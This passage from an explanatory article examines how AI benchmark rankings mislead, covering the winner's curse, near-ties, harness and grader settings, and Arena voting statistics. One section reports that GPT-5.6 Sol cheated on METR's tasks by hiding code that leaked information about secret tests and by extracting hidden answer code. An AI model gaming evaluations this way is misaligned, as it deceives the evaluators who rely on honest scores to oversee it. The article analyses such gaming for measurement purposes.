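Nobody knows the true pass rates on a real benchmark, so Xu and colleagues tested the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark in half. They ranked the entries on one half, then scored the winner on the other, which had not been used to choose it. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. For SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. The uncorrected errors are larger here than on the full tables because half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the inflation of a whole one.

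The correction worked less well on individual results. For second place on SWE-bench Verified, it turned an error of +0.66 points into one of −0.72. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, it removed only 4.6 of the 7.8 points of error. The correction is therefore a good guide to the usual size of the error, but a much weaker guide to a particular entry's true score.

The theory behind the method assumes that entries form groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups. Xu and colleagues call this an idealization and give an example with two models and 500 tasks. If the true pass rates are 50% and 50.5%, the worse model wins 43% of the time. The winner's score is then about 1.2 points too high, and the correction removes most of the excess. If the rates are 50% and 60%, there is almost no inflation, but the method still subtracts about 0.2 points. Because it uses small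 draws, it also gives the better model only 97% of first places, when that model would actually win about 99.9% of the time.

The method also treats tasks as independent draws from one pool, but the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the correction for first place hardly changed (1.16 points), but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to four. Part of that drop may occur because this check doesn't use the smaller, noisier draws. The tier also grows to 29 entries if the intervals keep 99% of the draws instead of 80%. The tier's size is therefore uncertain. The doubt about first place is much firmer, because none of the top three got more than 34% of first places under any of the sampling schemes, and the third-placed entry came first most often when tasks were grouped by project.

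The intervals also come with no guarantee for the table as a whole. Two other papers, *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), construct rank ranges with such a guarantee. They start from a confidence interval for the gap between every pair of models and count a pair's order as settled only if its interval excludes zero. A model's best possible rank is then one more than the number of models settled as ranking above it. A table of 173 entries has 14,878 pairs, so the intervals have to be wide enough to be right about all of them at once. This makes the rank ranges wider, but a reader can rely on all of them together.

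Xu and colleagues use the answers from a single run of each model and the grades those answers received. Their intervals therefore leave out variation between runs, except where it already shows up as differences between tasks. The method does not account for leaked questions or selective reporting.

### Near-ties and the mix of questions

Redrawing tasks at random shows how chance can affect a ranking. But people choose benchmark questions, and a different choice could systematically favour different models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested this on five older benchmarks with hundreds of openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

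Zheng and Yang looked for questions on which a model family does better or worse than its models' general ability would predict. Educational testers call this differential item functioning (DIF) and use it to find exam questions that are harder for one group of students than for another group of equal ability. Zheng and Yang kept the half of the questions with the smallest family effects and weighted them so that the mix of subjects and difficulty stayed the same. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using models from one set of publishers and then scored models from other publishers. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and mix.

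The order of the whole table barely changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapping places. But among pairs within one percentage point of each other, between 31% and 47% reversed on four benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% with a typical random subset. The highest rate was 47.1%, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. There, the order of two near-tied models on the full test predicted their order on the selected questions hardly better than a coin toss, even though those questions were half of the test.

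The fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, showed no reliable effect. About 34% of its near-ties reversed, compared with 35% for a typical random subset of questions. Its near-ties were no more stable than those on the other benchmarks, but family differences didn't reverse them more often than a random choice of questions did.

No model family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that one family is better than the others. Near-ties within a single family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than they did on random subsets, so family differences explain only part of the effect. The size of the effect also depends on how the analysis adjusts for ability. With a different statistical model, the excess over random subsets fell from 17–29 points to 8–23, though it remained on the same four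 benchmarks. Zheng and Yang don't claim that the selected questions make a better test. It isn't known whether the strongest current models would behave the same way on long agent tasks, but a lead of less than a point needs more support than the score itself.

### A first place that mostly holds

Some models do keep first place when the problems are resampled. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 330 problems from current materials research, most of which require the model to give the outcome of a real study. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol (51.4%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (47.6%), Claude Opus 5.5 (47.3%) and GLM-5.3 (45.0%). When Chen and colleagues redrew the 330 problems 10,000 times, Astra came first in 97% of the draws.

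Astra's first place is far more stable than the top of SWE-bench Verified, although its lead is only 2.3 points. One reason is that Astra had four rivals instead of 172. Another is probably that the two GPT-6 models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Astra's score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, but a first place this stable implies a standard error of only about 1.2 points for its lead over Sol.

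Even so, a paired test found no significant difference between Astra and Sol. This is consistent with the resampling, in which Astra lost first place in about 3% of the draws. A conventional test counts differences in both directions, which makes about 6%, just over the usual 5% limit. Astra's chance of winning on 330 new problems is also lower than 97%, at roughly 90%, because resampling treats the observed lead as the true one and doesn't allow for the error in that lead.

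The result also holds only for the five general-purpose models. Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on materials science, and it scored 55.4%, the highest in the study, but they left it out of the resampling. Astra's first place is therefore good evidence only that it leads the other four general-purpose models on this kind of problem.

### Three kinds of tie

People say that two models "tie" in three different situations, and each calls for a different check.

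Some ties are produced by rounding. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 73 on version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, but two scores that round to 73 can be almost a full point apart. Conversely, scores that round to 50 and 51 may differ by only a tenth of a point. Readers can check the decimals or the number of tasks passed, then judge the gap like any other. Even when the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each solved exactly 396 of 500 tasks, they may have solved different ones and might not tie on a new set.

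The data can also leave the order of two models unresolved, even if their scores differ, when the paired interval for the gap includes zero. Both ends of the interval matter because they show how large a lead either model could plausibly have. An interval from −1 to +1 point rules out a big difference, while one from −10 to +12 mostly shows that the test was too small. Unresolved ties don't carry over from one pair to the next. On FrontierMat, Sol is not significantly different from Astra or from DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Astra is significantly ahead of DeepSeek. Any division into tiers has to split some chain like this, so the order of two models in different tiers may still be unresolved.

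Finally, a study can show that two models are equivalent within a stated margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that an ordinary test can't do this, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. In practice, as in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), this means checking that the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin.

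Models A and B from the earlier example, with 397 and 393 passes out of 500, show how the last two situations can overlap. With a correlation of 0.7, the 90% interval for A's lead runs from about −1.5 to +3.1 points. The order is unresolved, but the models are equivalent within four points. They are not shown to be equivalent within two. If the models are in fact equally good, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is:

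n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × q/e²

Here e is the margin and q is the share of tasks that exactly one of the two models solves. For A and B, q is 0.1, so a margin of two points would require about 2,100 tasks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses 0.84 in place of 1.28. That would lower the requirement to about 1,500 tasks, but the chance of success would be only 60%, not the 80% the paper states.

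Whether two scores count as equivalent depends on who sets the margin, and when. *NOLLI* (2026), which gives models the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean, allowed a margin of ten points. Four models did detectably better in one language, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as practically equivalent across the two. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five points to compare eight models within one group, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. Both margins may suit their purpose, but they are too wide to rank the leaders on most tables. On FrontierMat, for example, all five general-purpose models lie within nine points of each other.

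A reader who meets a claim of equivalence should find the margin, ask whether a difference of that size would matter for the job at hand, and check that the researchers fixed the margin before they saw the results. If they instead chose the smallest margin the data would pass, the result only rules out differences larger than that margin, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does not call that equivalence.

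## How test settings change a model's score

Error bars cover only chance error, but the evaluator's choices about how to run and grade a test can change a score by far more. SecEval, a set of cybersecurity questions, limited each answer to five tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran through a Microsoft service that rejects limits below 16 tokens, so every request failed. The scoring script searched the error messages for answers, matched a few letters by accident and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%.

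In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ran ten models on them. They found 15 recurring kinds of fault, with at least two in every benchmark. They then reran the benchmarks with the same questions and answer keys, but in a harness that standardised the prompts, limits and scoring as far as possible.

Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose five places on one benchmark and fell five on another. On MMLU-CS, a 100-question test, the old and new rankings were negatively correlated, and all four models built for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the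 changes.

The typical effect was much smaller than the extreme ones. Strict answer-matching, for example, lowered one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median drop among the affected models was 1.3 points. GPT-5.4 never moved by more than one place. It kept its place even on SecEval, so the original ranking there presumably used the repaired token limit. Berriche and colleagues had to choose between several defensible rules, so their standardised rankings aren't the true ones either. The audit shows that settings can reorder a table, but not how often this happens outside cybersecurity.

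### From the prompt to the spending limit

A model can fail questions it could otherwise answer if it doesn't follow the answer format set in the prompt. The prompt in CyberMetric, another of the audited benchmarks, contained a placeholder for the answer. Two models mostly returned nothing, one copied the placeholder and one continued the instructions. All four gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder. On a test of recognising attack techniques, they compared a plain prompt, one with worked examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The choice of prompt changed a model's score by a median of 7 points and by as much as 40.

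Tools let a model hand part of a task to other software. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize gives models no extra tools by default. In a separate test, it let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run code, and Astra wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and get through mazes. The human testers had no code interpreter. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

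Reasoning effort controls how much private reasoning a model produces before it answers. Higher effort usually raises the score, as it did for GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, but evaluators don't always test every level. ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at "High" effort because the testing window was short, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The model's score of 30.16% may therefore not be its best.

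Extra attempts raise a score if the evaluator counts the best one. A model with a 60% chance of passing a task has an 84% chance of passing at least once in two tries. If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, a model averages 50% on a single attempt, 67% on the better of two and 83% on the best of five. Earlier attempts can also help if the harness saves what the model learned. Agno, which makes agent software, reports 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but only in "warm" runs that reused lessons from earlier runs. Its run of Gemini 3.7 Flash started with lessons from GPT-5.6.

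Limits on time and money count against slow or expensive models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks unfinished tasks as wrong. ARC Prize also has a policy of capping each run at $10,000 but has not applied it consistently. Each of the twelve Astra runs it published cost more than $17,000, so a strict cap would have excluded them all.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games at six effort levels in two harnesses. The score depends on whether a model finishes the games and how many actions it needs compared with human players.

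| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The harnesses differ in how they handle the model's memory. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It carries the model's private reasoning over from one request to the next and summarises long conversations, a process called compaction.

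OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much on this benchmark. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

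Astra's results show that one setting can change the effect of another. Across effort levels, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored lower at low effort than at none. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so chance may account for part of that difference.

Astra's 62.7% can be used to compare it with other models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the same Standard harness, about 55 points lower. The 62.7% also measures how well Astra plays when it has to keep its own notes. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games while keeping its own notes.

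The 99.9% score is evidence that Astra, combined with OpenAI's memory features, can play these games almost perfectly. With the same harness and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. OpenAI cited the 99.9% in its launch post to say that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling, which is fair for this set-up. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't reflect how open-ended the real world is.

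The comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, is unsound because it mixes scores from the two harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published the comparison too. A July headline in The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, had a similar problem. The article compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol had played the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 had played the unpublished games in the official harness.

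A harness can also contain knowledge of the test itself. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played in a hand-crafted harness, then 0% on an unfamiliar game. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with that harness. If this self-reported figure holds up, Opus 5 and Astra can both get close to 100% in a suitable harness, and the test is then of little use for judging which model is better.

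Settings can change while a lab is announcing its results. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort run, but the company then switched to the higher score from the high-effort run. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five other figures after publication. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from an effort level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a lab reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offers a less suspicious explanation, which is that the model version, harness and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. He suggests that labs should say what changed whenever they revise a figure. Self-promotion doesn't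 explain every edit, since the ExploitBench revision made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller.

### Graders and partial credit

A grader has to find the answer in a model's output before scoring it. On RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, a small model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its output had to match the answer exactly, and 80.0% when only the beginning of the same output had to match.

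How a benchmark treats unreadable answers can matter even more. On one CTI-Bench task, Google's Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, both correctly. The benchmark's scoring left out the other 998, which produced a score of 100%. Counting those as wrong would have given 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt and grading, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%, so neither earlier figure was a useful measure of its ability.

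Benchmarks differ in how much credit they give for incomplete or inexact answers. Some SecEval questions have several correct options, and a model that picks only one of them gets no credit. For questions about who carried out an attack, CTI-Bench has both a strict rule and a lenient one that accepts related names for a hacking group, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear. AthenaBench uses only strict right-or-wrong scoring. A model's scores under these different rules were up to 70 points apart.

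Changing the language model that grades the answers usually has a smaller effect. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis began using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to grade Humanity's Last Exam (a set of difficult academic questions) and the company's own tests of long-document reasoning and factual knowledge. It chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment. Luna replaced GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Scores rose slightly, which suggests that the old graders had marked some correct answers wrong.

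When Artificial Analysis switched to new graders, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The same models stayed at the top of the index. Artificial Analysis also updated the tasks and grading of a banking test on the same day, so the new graders may not have caused all of Muse Spark's gain.

### When a model cheats

METR tests AI agents on more than 100 software tasks. To estimate an agent's "time horizon", it first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

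P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different values for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same harness.

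| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates are so far apart because few of METR's tasks are long enough to measure a horizon this long precisely. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve falls to 50% only at lengths well beyond them, and regrading a few attempts can then move that point a long way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

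Sol's rank also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of over 270 hours would put Sol far ahead.

Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure measures how well a model does the task as set, but it may understate the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for exploiting faults in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting values a robust measurement. It also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so applying the same rule every time doesn't remove the influence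 of the settings.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the time horizon. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### When a second model answers

One row in a ranking can describe two models. For example, evaluators ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a setup where another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts. Engineers call the second model a fallback, and sending different prompts to different models is called routing.

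If a share f of the prompts goes to the fallback, the combined score is:

score = (1 − f) × (main model's score on its prompts) + f × (fallback's score on its prompts)

Suppose a service sends 5% of prompts to a fallback model, which scores 20 points lower on them than the main model would have. The total score is then one point lower than the main model's own score. But if the main model would have refused those prompts and received no marks for them, the fallback raises the total. On a test in a sensitive subject, the share of prompts sent to the fallback could be much larger than 5%.

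Critics object that such a row compares a service with a model. If every other row shows one model answering all the prompts, readers can't tell how much of Fable 5's score came from Fable 5. Defenders reply that a customer who sends the same prompts gets the same mixture of answers, so a score without the fallback would describe a product the customer can't use.

The reply works for a buyer if the test and the product route prompts in the same way. It doesn't justify using the score as evidence of what Fable 5 can do alone or how good Anthropic's best model is. Labeling the score with both models and the share of prompts each answered would serve both buyers and readers who want to assess the models.

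### Identical settings or the best for each

Identical settings show which model does better under one set of conditions, and they stop a lab from rising in the ranking through extra work on its harness. But the same settings can suit some models much better than others. SecEval applied a five-token limit to every model, which disabled GPT-5.4. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it puts them at a disadvantage. The Decoder describes a related dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of connection for OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude.

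Testing each model with its best settings measures how much a user can get out of it. But nobody can be sure which settings are best, so the result partly depends on how much time and money someone spent looking for them. The labs know their own models well, but they also benefit from high scores. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, which makes sense for customers of those products. A company that runs several labs' models in its own software may learn more from a neutral harness.

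François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has proposed a rule between the two. He excludes harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between labs, but considers it acceptable if the evaluator reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both of its harnesses.

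A claim that one model is better than another is strongest when it holds both in a neutral harness and with the best settings for each model. At high effort in the neutral Standard harness, Astra's 54.8% is well above the 30.16% that Opus 5 scored in ARC Prize's official test, although the two labs' "high" settings may not allow the same amount of reasoning. With the best settings for each, Astra's figure is 99.9%, and the only figure for Opus 5 is a harness maker's claim of 99.95%. The evidence for Astra's lead on these games therefore comes only from the Standard harness.

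## Rankings built from human votes

On Arena, visitors enter a request, compare the answers of two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if the voter didn't know the names, and the site draws two new models after each vote.

Arena discards some votes before it calculates its rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that thins out the most frequently repeated prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter removes conversations where the user tries to find out which model is answering (less than 4%). Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary.

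### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the remaining votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for contests between pairs. Each AI model i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

The calculation finds the model strengths that would make the recorded votes most likely. Two models that voters have never compared directly can still be rated on the same scale, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

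Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale like the one used in chess. If model i's rating is d points higher than model j's, the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 30-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes that aren't ties. A 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. The 118-point lead that Claude Opus 4.6 once had over GLM-5 in the coding section corresponds to 66%.

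The Elo system, which Arena used at first, has the same curve but updates the ratings after every contest:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 10, a model that should win 54% of the time gains 4.6 points for a win and loses 5.4 for a defeat. The order of the contests matters because recent ones count for more. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that a running score like this never settles, while a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes converges on the true strengths if these are fixed. Bradley-Terry therefore suits released AI models better, since they normally stay the same, whereas chess players get better and worse.

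In July 2026, the top ten models in Arena's text ranking were within about 30 points of each other. By 22 November, after 9.2 million votes on 427 models, the range was 26 points (Arena, 2026). The last column of the table below is calculated from the formula.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Decisive votes the leader should win against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1520 | 51.0% |
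| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (extra high) | 1512 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (max) | 1512 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1507 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (high) | 1504 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1503 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1502 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1502 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1501 | 53.7% |

So even against the tenth model, voters should prefer the leader's answer only about 54 times in 100.

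### Intervals and shared ranks

Small rating gaps take a lot of votes to establish. If two models are almost evenly matched, n direct votes between them give a standard error of about 347/√n points for the gap. A 7-point lead like Gemini 4 Carbon's would need about 9,500 such votes to be statistically significant. On the same day, Carbon led the software and IT category by one point (Arena, 2026), which would need more than 460,000. Arena also counts each model's votes against all other models, but the amount of evidence required is similar.

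Arena (2026) lists a model once its rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes and typically more. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well known, the 95% interval would be about plus or minus 22 points. Its full width of about 44 points is larger than the gap between first and tenth place in November.

Until July 2025, Arena calculated its 95% intervals by resampling the votes. It then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same results, and began giving less weight to frequent pairings so that heavily tested models don't dominate the fit. The reweighting widens the intervals. A study described in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. When they weren't, a new model could appear stronger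 than it was. Reweighting reduces the imbalance, but a new model still has few votes.

Models with overlapping intervals used to share a rank. Under Arena's current method, every model gets its own rank, plus a "rank spread" that runs between these limits:

- best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

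Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a cautious rule. In a sample calculation in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, on data from July 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth, with an interval from 1072.9 to 1085.9, and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked ninth, with an interval from 1059.4 to 1075.0. The intervals overlap, so the two count as tied. But their ratings are 12 points apart, about 2.3 standard errors if the errors are independent, so the difference would be significant in a direct test. Two models can even count as tied when their own intervals don't overlap, if a third model's interval overlaps both.

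The overview table of 22 November lists ten distinct ranks without intervals or rank spreads, so a reader who sees only that page cannot tell that there are ties.

### Adjusting for style

A model can win votes through the formatting of its answers as well as their content. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that people and graders favor lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that models can exploit this preference to rise on Arena and similar rankings.

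In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula, as if the difference in length between two answers had a rating of its own. In simplified form:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(d + w × s)/400))

Here s is the difference in style between the two answers, and w is the effect of style. The calculation estimates w and the ratings together from the votes. The first version gave a separate w to each of four style features: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. If a model wins mostly because its answers are longer, the adjustment attributes those wins to length and lowers the model's rating. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

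Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may accompany a better answer. Similarly, a long answer may be padded, or it may cover more of the question, in which case adjusting for length removes some credit for real quality. The right adjustment also depends on the type of request. In August 2025 Arena left style control off its search ranking because style had a different effect there.

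Arena uses the same technique to correct for biases unrelated to writing. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of chats with a single model into battles between two random models. In those votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, as did any model from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias before counting the votes.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

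In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and a version of it reached second place on Arena. According to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because the downloadable model didn't seem better than the ones ranked below it.

The ranked model was a different version, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules. According to Surge AI, the customized version answered the question "what time is it?" with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but did not give the time.

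The released version of Maverick placed far lower, at 260th of 427 in November 2026. The experimental version is no longer ranked, but in the July 2025 sample it fell between Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were 158th and 161st in November 2026. The two versions were therefore probably about a hundred places apart. Some of that gap may come from style control, which the sample calculation didn't include.

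### The best of many private tries

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried on Arena. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that such private testing, together with unequal access to data, had distorted the ranking. The paper drew on records of 2 million battles and data on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

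To find unreleased models, the researchers collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's ranking for image tasks. Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so the counts are approximate. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on Arena, and the study began after Cohere noticed how seldom the site showed one of its models.

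A lab that tests N variants and publishes only the best gets a higher score even if all N are identical. The expected top score is:

expected best = true rating + c(N) × s

Here s is the standard error of one rating, and c(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for 10 draws, 1.87 for 20, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. This is the same winner's curse as before, but among one lab's variants instead of rival models. With 3,000 votes per variant, s is about 6.3 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 13 points by chance, enough to move from fifth place to second in the November table.

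Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of t, the expected gain is c(N) × √(s² + t²), and luck accounts for s²/(s² + t²) of it.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, probably a leftover from an earlier version. Arena replied that the original simulation had drawn ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation didn't use the Bradley-Terry model. The revised paper uses it. Arena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

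The formulas explain most of this disagreement. For identical variants under Arena's conditions, they give a gain of 14 points, close to Arena's figure of 11. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a total spread of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points, and the rest would come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants. New votes would remove only the part due to luck.

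Arena considers this second part a benefit, because testing helps labs find their best models. Singh and colleagues reply that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer gets many tries. The Maverick case supports their concern, since the variant voters liked most wasn't the one Meta released.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary noise, but a lab that can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors. The versions probably did differ, although the researchers chose to show the two extremes.

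Arena also rejected the charges of secrecy and favouritism. LMSYS (2024) had published rules in March 2024 that allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models, with results shared privately. Arena says any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, though at least four of Cohere's were part of the study. But in the same reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" in future that labs may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

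### Who gets the votes and the data

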